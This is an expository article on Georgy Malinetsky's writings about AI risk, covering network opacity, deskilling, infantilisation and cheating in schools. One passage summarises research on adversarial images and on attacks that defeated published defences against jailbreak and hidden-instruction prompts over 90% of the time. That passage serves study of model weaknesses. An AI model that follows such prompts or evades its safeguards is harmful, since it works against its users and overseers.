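# Georgy Malinetsky's lectures on artificial intelligence and its risks to humanity

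## Who Malinetsky is and where he speaks about AI

Georgy Malinetsky is a Russian mathematician who heads the department for modelling nonlinear processes at the Keldysh Institute of Applied Mathematics in Moscow. He also writes and lectures for a broad Russian audience about science, schooling, war and the country's future, and has returned repeatedly to artificial intelligence since at least 2020. He argues, roughly, that AI is a good assistant as long as people give it a narrow job, but becomes dangerous when they let it make their decisions.

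### Career and posts

The outline of his career comes from Podlazov (2026), *70 лет Георгию Геннадьевичу Малинецкому* ("Georgy Gennadievich Malinetsky at 70"), a birthday tribute by a colleague at the same institute. It is warm, as such tributes usually are, so its praise from personal recollection is less reliable than its dates and job titles.

Malinetsky, a native of Ufa who turned 70 on 3 February 2026, studied physics at Moscow State University, graduated with honours in 1979 and did graduate work at the Keldysh Institute. The Soviet state had set up the institute in 1953 to do the mathematics for its nuclear and space programmes. His supervisors, Alexander Samarskii and Sergei Kurdyumov, studied reaction–diffusion systems, media in which something such as heat both builds up locally and spreads. When the build-up outruns the spreading, the equations can produce a "blow-up regime", in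 which a quantity reaches infinity in a finite time. Malinetsky wrote both of his dissertations, in 1982 and 1990, on the patterns that form in such media. Experimenters later observed one phenomenon predicted in this work, chaotic spiral waves, which matter in cardiac arrhythmia.

He then moved to forecasting, studying how to measure chaos from a series of observations and how to anticipate rare disasters. This work included neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on connection weights learned from examples. According to Podlazov, he helped develop pattern-recognising networks whose elements behave chaotically, which sharply reduced false recognitions, though Podlazov gives no figures. Malinetsky therefore had direct experience with the technology well before it became a public topic.

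He then applied the same methods to people. He led a large project on the theory of risk management, modelled higher education and innovation in Russia, and helped to found what he calls mathematical history. Podlazov credits him with about 1,000 scientific works and more than 150 popular and political ones. His author page on Math-Net.Ru, *Malinetskii, Georgii Gennad'evich*, lists 134 publications. Math-Net.Ru is an index of Russian mathematics and has little reason to include essays on culture or demography, so the gap gives an idea of how much of his output lies outside mathematics. He is also editor-in-chief of the journal *Artificial Intelligence: Theory and Practice* and chairs the boards of two book series that have published more than 150 titles in total.

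In *Цивилизационные вызовы и большие научно-технические проекты России* ("Civilisational Challenges and Russia's Big Science and Technology Projects"), a speech from late 2023, Malinetsky introduced himself as a member of the scientific council of the Military-Industrial Commission, the government body that coordinates the Russian defence industry. He said that his institute and this council largely determine how he sees the questions under discussion, so his membership bears directly on how he talks about AI.

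### Synergetics and the third nature

Nearly all of his arguments about AI rely on four ideas from Kurdyumov's school. Malinetsky and two members of his department, Akhromeeva and Toropygina, explain these ideas in "Artificial Intelligence and the Revolution in Culture" (2025).

Self-organisation is the appearance of order in a system that exchanges matter, energy or information with its surroundings, without anyone directing it from outside. An unplanned footpath forms across a lawn in this way, because each walker prefers the grass that others have already flattened and flattens it a little more.

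The German physicist Hermann Haken named the theory of such processes synergetics, from the Greek words for "joint" and "action". He used the name for both the study of wholes with properties that none of their parts has and the joint work of mathematicians, engineers, natural scientists and humanists that this study needs. In the article's example, employees in the smoking room all complain that management's proposal is nonsense, then vote for it unanimously at the meeting, a result that their individual opinions would not have predicted.

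Order parameters are the few leading variables that determine how a whole complex system behaves. One example is traffic density on a motorway, which sets everyone's speed once it passes a certain level, whatever car they drive. Malinetsky also applies this idea to thinking. He argues that a person making a decision can weigh five to seven factors at most, so schools should teach people to find the ones that govern the rest.

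Malinetsky calls the information and telecommunications space "third nature", after the biosphere (first) and the technosphere (second). He gives the example of a Moscow metro carriage where nine out of ten seated passengers are looking at their phones, so their attention is in the third nature while they travel through the second.

How much weight self-organisation carries for him is clearest from a piece of mathematics in the same article. Thomas Malthus assumed that a population grows in proportion to its size:

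dN/dt = aN

Here N is the number of individuals and a is a constant. According to the article, species from amoebas to elephants follow this law when resources are plentiful. For humans it substitutes an equation from the physicist Sergei Kapitsa, in which growth goes with the square of the population:

dN/dt = N²/(τK²), with τ = 42 years and K = 67,000

The solution is N = τK²/(2025 − t), where t is the calendar year. In this formula, N becomes infinite in 2025, a blow-up regime like the ones Malinetsky studied as a young man. Growth is proportional to the square of the population because people help each other survive. They pass useful techniques from region to region and from parents to children, so a larger population grows faster per head.

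The formula fits the actual population well for a long time. For 1960 it gives about 2.9 billion people, when there were about 3 billion. For 2020 it gives nearly 38 billion, when there were fewer than 8 billion. Malinetsky and colleagues acknowledge that the curve is an approximation and say that growth slowed within a single generation as birth rates fell. The good fit before then is evidence that the human population grew faster than exponentially, but it doesn't show that cooperation between strangers was the reason. They need that explanation because they go on to call self-organisation humanity's main trump card in evolution. Anyone who accepts that premise will see a technology that loosens ties between people as a threat to the species' chief advantage.

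The theory of self-organisation also gives him a reason to admire AI. Kurdyumov, whom he calls his teacher, used to tell students to wait ten or twenty years and watch the theory change reality. In the speech, Malinetsky said that this had happened. No programmer writes the rules in a neural network; the connections between artificial neurons shift during training until the network can do something that no single neuron can. So he regards the technology as a success of his own school, but worries about how it will affect the self-organisation that holds a society together.

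Malinetsky also treats the third nature as both an opportunity and a danger. In the speech, he describes it as territory that Russia must occupy, as it once did with the atom and space. He proposed a ministry of mathematical and computer industry under its own deputy prime minister, and a 200- to 250-fold increase in spending on AI. In his newspaper column *Реабилитируйте науку!* ("Rehabilitate Science!"), Malinetsky (2024) again named the third nature as one of two national priorities, the other being biotechnology and medicine. In the 2025 article on culture, he describes it mostly as a place where people lose their free time and their habit of acting together.

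### Whom he addresses

Malinetsky's columns appear in *Zavtra* ("Tomorrow"), a Moscow weekly that the novelist Alexander Prokhanov founded in the 1990s. The paper is patriotic, favors a strong Russian state, approves of much of the Soviet record, and opposes Western influence and the liberal reforms of the 1990s. Malinetsky also has an author's page at the Izborsk Club, a circle of conservative writers and academics with a similar outlook, whose central figure is also Prokhanov.

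AI is a small part of what Malinetsky writes for *Zavtra*. In June 2026, the thirteen most recent columns on his author page included pieces on Korea, China, Donald Trump's return and Russian demography, and only one had AI in its title. The paper also publishes other people's views on AI, some of them starker than his. In *Опасная метафора* ("A Dangerous Metaphor"), an interview published on 3 December 2026, Vardan Bagdasaryan says that artificial intelligence is only a metaphor and that human beings are degrading while their technology advances (Bagdasaryan and Goncharov, 2026). Malinetsky thinks the technology is real and wants more of it built in Russia.

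He shares the paper's loyalty to the state, though not to its officials. "Rehabilitate Science!" welcomes President Putin's targets for research but criticizes the science ministry for paying researchers by the number of articles they publish. It also criticizes the 2014 reform that turned the Academy of Sciences into what he calls a club.

His scholarly articles on AI are for a different audience, specialists in cultural studies. Their journal *Observatory of Culture* published him on AI in 2020 and 2025, and in 2023 it printed *Развитие культуры и императивы новой реальности* ("The Development of Culture and the Imperatives of the New Reality"), which he wrote with Volnov. His 2023 speech had a third audience, which seems to have been a meeting of diplomats and foreign-policy scholars. The text doesn't give the forum or the day, but in it he quotes a Putin speech of 5 October 2023, discusses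 the work of Russian embassies, and closes by inviting colleagues who deal with international affairs to write for his book series.

### His statements on AI, by date

- 2020: Akhromeeva, Malinetsky and Posashkov (2020), in *Искусственный интеллект как проблема культуры* ("Artificial Intelligence as a Problem of Culture"), warned that leaving humanity's "last questions" to AI could end in global catastrophe. The article predates the spread of large language models, the text-trained neural networks behind today's chatbots, which makes it the baseline for anything he changed later.
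- Late 2023: the speech on civilisational challenges treated AI as part of a national computing project. A full text exists.
- 2024: the Keldysh Institute published his 104-page monograph on computing as a factor in Russia's strategic stability. A second book of that year, on the imperatives of Russia's development, has "artificial intelligence" in its subtitle. Podlazov's bibliography supplies the titles of both.
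- 6 August 2024: "Rehabilitate Science!" appeared in *Zavtra*. It is about science policy and touches on computing in passing.
- 17 November 2024: *Zavtra* published "ИИ-цивилизация" ("AI Civilisation"), the one recent column with AI in its title. His author page gives the title and date.
- 2025: a journal of the defence industry carried his article on AI development in Russia, with proposals. The reference list of his 2026 paper supplies the title.
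- 2025: Malinetsky and colleagues published their article on AI and culture. They had submitted it on 16 January, and the journal accepted it on 4 July, so it reflects the state of the technology at about the start of that year.
- 2026: Ivanov and Malinetsky (2026), in *Социальный и гуманитарный контексты искусственного интеллекта* ("Social and Humanitarian Contexts of Artificial Intelligence"), set out the risks of AI as a series of paradoxes, leaving military uses and economic prospects aside. Vladimir Ivanov is an economist and a member of the presidium of the Russian Academy of Sciences.

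"AI Civilisation", the two books and the defence article show that Malinetsky kept returning to the subject in 2024 and 2025. Their titles are poor evidence of what he argues in them, and guessing at their contents would add nothing.

### What the record can and cannot settle

The 2023 speech is the only one of his talks with a readable text, though others may well survive on video. *Zavtra*'s website links to its associated video channel, День ТВ (Den TV). The Keldysh Institute also holds a conference each February called "Designing the Future", whose 2024 proceedings Malinetsky edited. At the 2023 meeting, on 2 and 3 February, Ageev, Gromov and colleagues (2023) presented a "Russian report to the Club of Rome" in *Сплетённый мир* ("The Interwoven World"), and the institute posted a video next to the printed paper. Malinetsky has also appeared on television. In *Вызов науки* ("The Challenge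 of Science"), Malinetsky (2026) recalls *Brainstorm*, a discussion programme that TV Tsentr showed at one in the morning on Mondays between 2012 and 2014. He appeared on it with Ivanov, his later co-author, to defend the old Academy of Sciences.

An article by Malinetsky and colleagues mentions a lecture one of them gave to about 250 first-year physics students at Moscow State University, none of whom had heard of the poet and mathematician Omar Khayyam. A student asked what problems "your and our generation" should solve. The lecturer replied that the problems were the same and asked whom the student meant by "your generation". The student said Omar Khayyam's generation. The article doesn't name the lecturer, but it was very probably Malinetsky, who published a *Zavtra* column called "On Behalf of the Generation of Omar Khayyam" in September 2023.

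Views in a co-authored work can't always be traced to one person this way. The same article includes a story in which the chess champion Mikhail Botvinnik came to the institute to propose a chess-playing program, and an unnamed co-author flatly objected that chess should be left to people. When a view appears only in a joint paper, it is safest to credit all the co-authors.

Malinetsky reuses material, so a figure in one of his recent texts may be several years older than the list suggests. The 2023 speech, the 2025 article and the 2026 paper all repeat a forecast by the investor and AI specialist Kai-Fu Lee that half of working Americans will lose their present occupations within 10 to 15 years. The two later texts take it from the 2019 Russian edition of Lee's book. None of the three shortens the forecast's horizon, though at least seven years of it had passed by 2026. Malinetsky also reuses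 a comparison of AI spending. In the speech he put Russia's spending at 1/300 of China's, and Ivanov and Malinetsky put it at 1/350, citing an index for 2020.

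## What he says AI can and cannot do

Malinetsky rates AI's abilities highly. He believes it beats people at exams and at the hardest board games, and he has credited it with more abilities since language models appeared. But he doubts that people can rely on it, because developers train neural networks instead of programming them directly.

### Written programs and trained networks

People write ordinary programs line by line and make mistakes. Ivanov and Malinetsky put the industry average at 15 to 50 errors per thousand lines of code. For Windows XP they give 0.5 errors per thousand lines and 45 million lines, which works out at about 22,500 errors. They call this an acute and unsolved problem, but think a programmer could in principle find and fix every error with enormous effort.

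A trained network's weights come from examples, so there is no faulty line of code to find. The two argue that because nobody chose the weights, nobody knows what they will be or can correct the network when it does something unwanted. They conclude that people must treat such a system like another biological species.

The paper overstates the contrast between neural networks and ordinary programs. Developers can print out every weight in a network, but they don't know what each one contributes. They routinely correct networks by training them further on examples of the behaviour they want, though they can't change one rule and know that everything else will stay as it was. Ordinary programs are also harder to analyse than the paper suggests. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can tell, for every program, whether it will ever stop, and bugs in large programs can go undiscovered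 for decades.

The comparison with a species has merit. A shepherd can't see how a sheepdog's brain works, but trains the dog, watches it for months and keeps it away from jobs it does badly. This kind of trust fits the authors' advice to use AI as an assistant with a short list of duties. But it takes time, and a developer may replace a model before anyone has watched it for long.

Malinetsky reached this position in stages. In 2020, Akhromeeva, Malinetsky and Posashkov wrote about the "transparency problem". A person choosing a move considers a few options and relies on principles, intuition and experience instead of examining the rest. A network can get the same result by adjusting hundreds of thousands of weights. If it then recommends a management decision that nobody understands, the decision may save the situation, or it may end in disaster because the training examples contained nothing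 similar. The three predicted that testing AI systems would become a mass profession.

In 2025, Malinetsky, Akhromeeva and Toropygina presented the lack of hand-written code as an advantage of neural networks. They wrote that programmers make about one error per thousand lines and that spending more money barely lowers this rate, whereas a network learns from examples. They attributed the network's opacity to its superiority over human vision. By their account, the human eye has about 120 million rods and 7 million cones, with at most 20 levels of processing behind them, while a network can have billions of sensors and over a hundred levels. They compared asking a network to explain what it sees to asking a sighted person to describe the world's beauty to a blind person. By 2026, the lack of hand-written code had become Malinetsky's main reason for distrusting networks.

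### The argument from Newton's method

Ivanov and Malinetsky support their distrust with the equation z³ − 1 = 0, which has one solution among ordinary numbers and two more among the complex numbers. Complex numbers have the form a + bi, where i² = −1, and each marks a point on a plane, a units across and b units up. The three solutions, or roots, are 1, −0.5 + 0.866i and −0.5 − 0.866i, evenly spaced around a circle.

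Newton's method starts from a guess and improves it. At each guess it replaces the function f with its tangent, a straight-line approximation, and solves that easier problem instead. The next guess is z − f(z)/f′(z), where f′ is the slope. Here f(z) = z³ − 1 and f′(z) = 3z², so the rule is:

z → z − (z³ − 1)/(3z²) = (2z³ + 1)/(3z²)

A guess close to a root moves quickly towards it. Elsewhere the outcome can depend on very small differences, as two runs from neighbouring points show:

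| Step | Starting at −1 + 0.1i | Starting at −1 + 0.2i |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.34 + 0.13i | −0.37 + 0.26i |
| 2 | 1.60 + 1.74i | 0.33 + 1.71i |
| 3 | 1.06 + 1.10i | 0.12 + 1.10i |
| 4 | 0.70 + 0.59i | −0.19 + 0.67i |
| 5 | 0.54 + 0.01i | −0.71 + 0.81i |
| 6 | 1.52 − 0.02i | −0.51 + 0.82i |
| End | 1 | −0.5 + 0.866i |

The starting points are 0.1 apart, and after one step they are 0.13 apart. Both are then fairly near zero, where the rule divides by a small number and so moves them outwards. After the second step they are 1.27 apart, and they stay apart. If one colours every point on the plane by the root it leads to, the borders between the colours are fractal, meaning they show new detail at every magnification. Points of all three colours lie arbitrarily close to every point on a border.

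The authors then apply this to networks that recognise pictures by deciding which pattern in a catalogue a picture most resembles. They say that Newton's method applies to such problems, with the picture as the starting point and the answer as the root. They conclude that a slight change to the picture can produce a wrong answer. They cite an article on Newton's method in *Kvant*, a physics and mathematics magazine for school students.

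The analogy is loose because an image classifier normally passes a picture once through a fixed series of layers, while Newton's method repeats the same step. Layers can still magnify a small difference much as repeated steps do. But the fractal border has zero area, and away from it a small enough change in the starting point doesn't change the result. For example, every starting point close enough to 1 leads to 1. The example therefore proves that sensitive inputs can exist, but not how often a real system will encounter them.

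The example of Newton's method also fits badly with the contrast it is meant to support, that trained networks behave worse than written programs. Newton's method is a very short written program. Its single rule is public and has no bug, yet the outcome is hard to predict near the border.

Experiments provide better evidence for their case. In *Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks* (2013), Szegedy and colleagues made image classifiers mislabel photographs by altering them too slightly for people to notice. They found these alterations by deliberate search; random noise did much less harm. Language models have a similar weakness. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 published defences against prompts that get a model to break its rules or follow hidden instructions. Most of the defences' inventors had reported that attacks almost never succeeded,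 but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

Dangerous inputs can be rare in ordinary use and still easy for an opponent to find. This matters much more to a bank or an army than to someone asking for a recipe.

### Trusted AI and answers that people can check

"Trusted AI" is a Russian policy term for systems that are reliable, safe, transparent, accountable and ethical. Ivanov and Malinetsky list these properties and a few more, including fairness and productivity, and remark that neither philosophers nor wizards, let alone politicians, ever dreamed of such systems. They think officials have mistaken a wish for a real possibility. They quote a definition of "ethical" from a November 2025 resolution of the Presidium of the Russian Academy of Sciences, of which Ivanov is a member.

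Their objection is strong against trusting a whole system in every situation, but much weaker against trusting single answers that people can check. Mathematicians now check proofs with programs such as Lean, which accept a proof written in a formal language only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. People wrote these programs and can inspect their small core, so they are the kind that Ivanov and Malinetsky consider fixable. Mathematicians can then accept a proof that passes without understanding the weights of the network that found it.

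The best-known case came a few months after their paper, on 8 September 2026, when OpenAI published a computer-checked proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of liquids and gases. Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026) that about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours. The agents proved that, under these equations, a smooth outside force can drive a fluid to infinite speed in a finite time. This is a blow-up regime, like the ones in Malinetsky's early work on other equations.

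Even with a checker, someone must confirm that the formal statement means what mathematicians intended. Most decisions have no checker. The management decision in the 2020 paper is one example, since no program can certify that a reorganisation will work.

The 2026 paper also quotes a proposal for specialised Russian models with 10 to 20 billion parameters, which would provide "trusted solutions" for industry, medicine, finance and government. Such models would suit the authors' preference for narrow duties. But they would still be trained networks, so by the authors' argument, narrow duties would limit the damage from an error without making it easier to find.

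### Go, exams, IQ and programming

Malinetsky's favourite example of machine ability is the Chinese board game go. In all three papers, he and his co-authors describe AlphaGo's defeat of the world champion Ke Jie in May 2017, which the 2025 article treats as the end of go culture. In their account, the developers split a computer into two networks, gave them the rules and let them play each other. The 2025 and 2026 papers add that the machine saw no human games.

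That describes a later program, AlphaGo Zero, which learned from the rules alone. David Silver and colleagues at DeepMind made it public in October 2017 in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*. Ke Jie faced AlphaGo Master, which began its training on human games and then improved by playing against itself. AlphaGo Zero used one network that played both sides, and it beat Master by 89 games to 11. Ke Jie's defeat is therefore the wrong example, but the wider point is still correct, since a machine did surpass every human player without studying any of them.

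The 2025 article says that AI outperforms people in almost all university exams, including medical ones, and the 2026 paper says much the same. Neither gives a source, but the claim has held up well, and few people would now dispute it. If anything, Malinetsky was behind on AI's progress. The 2026 paper mentions a teacher, an acquaintance of one of the authors, who was alarmed that AI could already solve olympiad problems for schoolchildren. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind had reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025.

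His IQ figures are much less reliable. In a 2025 paper, he and his colleagues wrote that AI usually scores 150 to 180, above the level of a Nobel laureate. A 2026 paper put "a number of systems" at 150 to 160 and laureates at 140 to 150. Neither paper names the systems or the tests, though the later one gives the scale, with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. On that scale, about one person in 2,300 scores above 150 and one in 20 million above 180, and nobody has tested enough people to establish what a score of 180 means even for a human.

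An IQ score is informative about people because those who do well on one kind of puzzle tend to do well on others. The 2026 paper itself gives a reason to doubt that this holds for AI, since it describes systems with a laureate's IQ that still program "not too well". Ivanov and Malinetsky add that life is not an IQ contest, but they also use IQ as the vertical axis of Ivanov's "intellectual cross", a diagram of machines overtaking people.

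The remark about programming, which became outdated fastest, comes in a passage about future programmers at Moscow's Higher School of Economics, some of whom rely on AI while others try to learn the craft themselves. The paper's web references are dated 10 February 2026. In November, the evaluator METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. METR measures the length of task that a model completes half the time, counted in hours of skilled human work. This was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026 it had reached up to 27 hours on harder tasks with checkable answers, and models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimisation. By then, a student who relied on AI because it programmed well would have been right about its ability, even if relying on it weakened the student's own skills.

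### The October 2026 column on mathematics

Before AI began to solve famous problems in mathematics, Voitsekhovich and Malinetsky (2023) argued in *Куда движется математика?* ("Where Is Mathematics Heading?") that mathematics had entered a crisis together with industrial civilisation as a whole. They blamed a rationalism of fixed concepts, which in their view can't capture the developing objects that the theory of self-organisation studies.

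On 7 October 2026, a month after the Navier–Stokes proof, Malinetsky (2026) discussed it in *Zavtra*, in *Зеркало реальности* ("The Mirror of Reality"). He begins with two facts that seem to conflict: AI has solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, and 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, have signed an open letter that he takes to imply that AI has no place in mathematical research.

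That goes further than the passages the Russian press quoted. Karpenko (2026), in *Ведущие математики мира увидели угрозу в стремительном развитии ИИ* ("The World's Leading Mathematicians See a Threat in the Rapid Development of AI"), reports that the medallists see solving problems as only a tool and a measure of progress, and conceptual understanding and new ideas as the goal. They fear that a rush of AI results will leave researchers no time to develop methods or relate the results to earlier work. The newspaper *Vedomosti* (2026), in *Ведущие математики мира заявили об опасности ИИ для науки* ("The World's Leading Mathematicians Warn of AI's Danger to Science"), summarized their complaint as a difference between the aims of AI companies and those of science. A mathematician could share these concerns about purpose and pace while using AI every day.

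Malinetsky approaches the question of what AI can do through the history of mathematics. He takes from Leibniz the idea that mathematics is the science of possible worlds, while physics, chemistry and biology study the only one we have. Euclid proved that there are infinitely many prime numbers, although the number of atoms in the universe is finite. Lobachevsky built a consistent geometry that differs from Euclid's. Malinetsky says that mathematics split into theoretical and applied branches in the nineteenth century. He repeats a joke that theoretical mathematicians do what is possible in the way it should be done, while applied mathematicians do what is needed in whatever way they can.

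The Navier–Stokes equations belong to both branches. Malinetsky traces them back to Euler, who advised on the fountains at Frederick of Prussia's Sanssouci palace. Construction began in 1748, but the fountains never worked. Navier added viscosity to Euler's model in 1822, and Stokes extended it in 1845. *Уравнения, по которым считают* ("The Equations People Calculate With", *Troitsky Variant*, 2026) explains that people use the equations to design wings, forecast weather and estimate blood flow, and that the AI result will not make any of this easier. Engineers compute approximate solutions for particular flows, and a proof that one specially constructed flow reaches infinite speed does not change those computations.

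Malinetsky's division between theoretical and applied mathematics helps explain why a historic proof can have little immediate use. It doesn't set a limit on AI, since it doesn't restrict machines to theory. He comes closer to describing a limit when he writes that applied mathematics needs specialists who understand what to model and why.

Other mathematicians distinguish results from understanding. Math Scholar's *Mathematicians address artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that in May an OpenAI model found a counterexample to a conjecture Paul Erdős proposed in 1946. Collas (2026), in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, accepts that machines now produce theorems, proofs and refutations, but calls these the residue of mathematical work and says its product is human understanding. This view is close to the medallists' position. It is also a better guide to what people might lose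 when machines do the proving than the distinction between theoretical and applied mathematics.

### What changed between 2020 and 2026

In 2020 Malinetsky and his co-authors wrote that AI seems to understand and foresee better than people only because it calculates faster. They used the word "intellect" for problem-solving, and did not include feelings, empathy, inspiration, creativity or setting goals in it. They also appealed to Kurt Gödel's proof that a consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, and cited the physicist Roger Penrose among those who hold that the human mind is not a computer.

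The argument from Gödel's theorem depends on the extra premise that people can reliably see truths no machine could prove, and many logicians reject that premise. The theorem also does not prevent a machine from proving any particular result that a human mathematician can prove.

Another supposed limit in that paper was the prisoner's dilemma, in which two suspects must each decide whether to confess. The authors say that no calculation can settle the choice, but the prison terms they give make denying guilt better whatever the other suspect does. A suspect who denies guilt serves three years instead of five if the other also denies it, and goes free instead of serving one year if the other confesses. The difficulty is that two suspects who both reason this way serve three years each, when they could have served one each by confessing. People face this difficulty as much as machines do.

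The 2025 and 2026 papers do not mention Gödel or Penrose, and in them creativity no longer looks safe from AI. The 2025 article describes music that is 40% Mozart, 40% Beethoven and 20% Gershwin. It also mentions artists who lost about two-thirds of their European orders to neural networks that work worse than they do, but faster and more cheaply. It supposes that a personal system composing for one listener's mood and taste would do rather well. It notes one small weakness: "Miss AI", the winner of a 2024 beauty contest for generated women, had a different number of fingers in different pictures.

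The 2026 paper focuses on large language models. Ivanov and Malinetsky write that these models can translate more than a hundred languages, argue for or against any thesis on request, and write letters with jokes in them. They now say that AI can become a master, a prophet or a rival only if people allow it, so the limit that matters most to them has become one that people must impose. They also name a technical limit, which is that nobody can repair the network. They list "hallucinations", the false statements that language models present as fact, among the paper's keywords but never discuss them, although this is the most familiar fault of such models.

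## Loss of competence and dependence on machine decisions

People can keep AI in a limited role only if they still have the skill and the will to make their own decisions, and Malinetsky thinks they are losing both. He makes his fullest argument for this in the 2025 article with Akhromeeva and Toropygina. There he argues that humans outdid other species because they can organise themselves in large groups, but that computers and social networks weaken this ability and AI speeds up the damage. In his view, people then start to behave like children who expect someone else to know what to do, and they hand their decisions to machines and to whoever controls the machines.

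### Kapitsa's equation and human cooperation

The claim about cooperation relies on Kapitsa's equation, in which growth goes with the square of the population N. Malinetsky and colleagues describe its constant K as the effective size of a group in which people begin to act collectively, and τ as a typical time in a human life. Dividing the equation by N² and integrating gives 1/N = (2025 − t)/(K²τ). With their values for K and τ, this becomes:

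N ≈ 188.5 billion/(2025 − t)

The article prints t − 2025 in the denominator, which would make every past population negative. With the sign corrected, the formula compares with the usual estimates as follows:

| Year | Formula | Estimated population |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93 million | 170–300 million |
| 1800 | 0.84 billion | about 1 billion |
| 1900 | 1.5 billion | 1.6 billion |
| 1960 | 2.9 billion | 3.0 billion |
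| 1990 | 5.4 billion | 5.3 billion |
| 2010 | 12.6 billion | 7.0 billion |

The authors say the equation held for more than 200,000 years. It fits population estimates well from about 1800 to 1990, but for the year 1 it gives roughly half the estimated population or less.

The economist Michael Kremer showed in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993) that inventions alone could produce the same kind of growth. More people have more ideas, anyone can copy an idea, and better techniques feed more people. This requires strangers to imitate each other but not to cooperate.

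The timing is also a problem. According to the equation, growth per head is N/(K²τ), so it should keep rising with the population, but it peaked at a little over 2% a year in the 1960s. If it measured self-organisation, then self-organisation began to fail before most people had used a computer. If growth slowed because birth rates fell, as the article says, the curve is not evidence of how computers affect cooperation. The article's premise is still plausible without the equation, because humans cooperate with strangers on a scale that no other large animal matches. The article quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari on this point.

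### Isolation and Berne's "Child"

The article is somewhat inconsistent about social networks. It lists them with language, religion and printing as tools that help people to organise, but also says that computers are destroying self-organisation. It attributes this to overload, arguing that people who receive far more information than they can use stop valuing any of it and withdraw from each other. Akhromeeva, Malinetsky and Posashkov had been more hopeful in 2020, when they wrote that the Bible told people to love their neighbour, while the internet lets them love someone far away, and help or warn that person.

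Ivanov and Malinetsky describe couples who sit with their arms around each other while each looks at a phone. They expect thoughtless use of AI to make this alienation much worse, and cite Russia's divorce rate, which they put at eight divorces for every ten marriages. Their own figures for 2024 (644,500 divorces and 880,000 marriages) give 7.3 per ten. The rate was about 8.4 in 2002, before smartphones, so it is poor evidence of the effect of phones.

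In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) report a four-week trial in which 981 people used ChatGPT. The heaviest users ended up lonelier and socialised less. But participants chose how long to use it, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use.

Malinetsky calls the psychological result infantilisation. He takes the idea from Eric Berne, an American psychiatrist who divided the personality into Child, Parent and Adult. In the 2025 article, the Child believes that someone else, perhaps a spouse, a boss or a president, knows what to do and will protect those who obey. The Parent follows tradition. The Adult sees that circumstances have changed, solves the problems he or she is responsible for, and accepts the blame for failures.

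Berne's theory fits this use badly. He thought that everyone moves between the three states all day, and he saw the Child as the source of creativity as well as dependence. The article's evidence is also thin. It says that television news has dropped economic statistics in favour of the dollar rate and the oil price, and that *Star Wars*, *Harry Potter* and similar films fill the list of the hundred biggest box-office successes. Family films sell a lot of tickets because parents and children go together, which has little to do with who makes the parents' decisions.

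There is better evidence from medicine that people defer to machines. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists rate breast scans alongside suggestions that supposedly came from AI. The least experienced gave the right rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right, and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%. Skill protected the experts to some extent, which makes any loss of skill more serious.

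### Chess, doctors and programmers

In 2020, before language models spread, Malinetsky and his co-authors wrote that people who hand their work and knowledge to machines gain something but lose a good deal. They complained that internet users had acquired a reflex to google instead of thinking, remembering or guessing. They described culture as a ladder that people climb from elementary skills to mastery, whether in music, mathematics or chess. AI reaches mastery by another route, so it gives learners no intermediate steps to follow.

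Chess is Malinetsky's main example. The 2020 paper says that computers ruined the game and that interest in it fell catastrophically. The 2025 article says that chess culture ended after a computer beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. Spectators now have the best move on their phones and wait to see whether the grandmaster will find it, which the article calls "intellectual striptease".

They may be right that this spoils some of the pleasure of watching, but people have not stopped playing. Chess.com, the largest chess site, passed 100 million registered members in December 2022 and 200 million in 2025. Many of those accounts must be idle or duplicates, but chess culture can't be dead if the site added 100 million of them in about three years.

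Professional go players also did not get worse after AI defeated them. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty*, graded 5.8 million moves by professionals between 1950 and 2021. The quality of play had changed little for decades but rose after AlphaGo's victories, and players tried more new moves. The important difference from office work is that go professionals study with the machine and then have to play without it.

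Doctors who work with AI every day may be losing skill. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had started using AI to spot growths in the bowel. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it and the three months after. The doctors found adenomas, which can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after.

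This large drop supports Malinetsky more directly than anything he cites. But a heavier workload or a different mix of patients could explain part of it. The centres did 1,382 examinations in the second period, up from 795, and even with AI, doctors found adenomas in only about 25% of patients, a smaller share than before AI was introduced.

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) describes a randomised experiment on how programmers learn new skills, though it did not test whether they lose old ones. In it, 52 programmers were asked to complete tasks with a Python library they didn't know, and half had an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, without AI, that half scored 50% on average and the others 67%. The assistant saved about two minutes, too little to rule out chance. Participants who asked it to explain ideas tended to do well, while those who let it write everything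 did badly. This comparison is weaker evidence than the main result because participants chose how to use the assistant.

### Pupils who copy and teachers who leave

Cheating became a much larger part of Malinetsky's case after language models appeared. Ivanov and Malinetsky write that copying is far easier than understanding, and fear that AI could paralyse the whole education system. They note that Russians spent 158 million roubles on hidden earphones during the 2025 exam season.

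A school experiment supports the lectures' point about copying. *Generative AI without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) reports on nearly 1,000 Turkish secondary-school pupils who practised maths with an ordinary chatbot, with a tutoring version that gave hints instead of answers, or without AI. The ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48%, but the pupils who used it then did 17% worse than the group without AI on an exam that everyone took without AI. The tutoring version raised practice scores by 127% but made no measurable difference to exam results.

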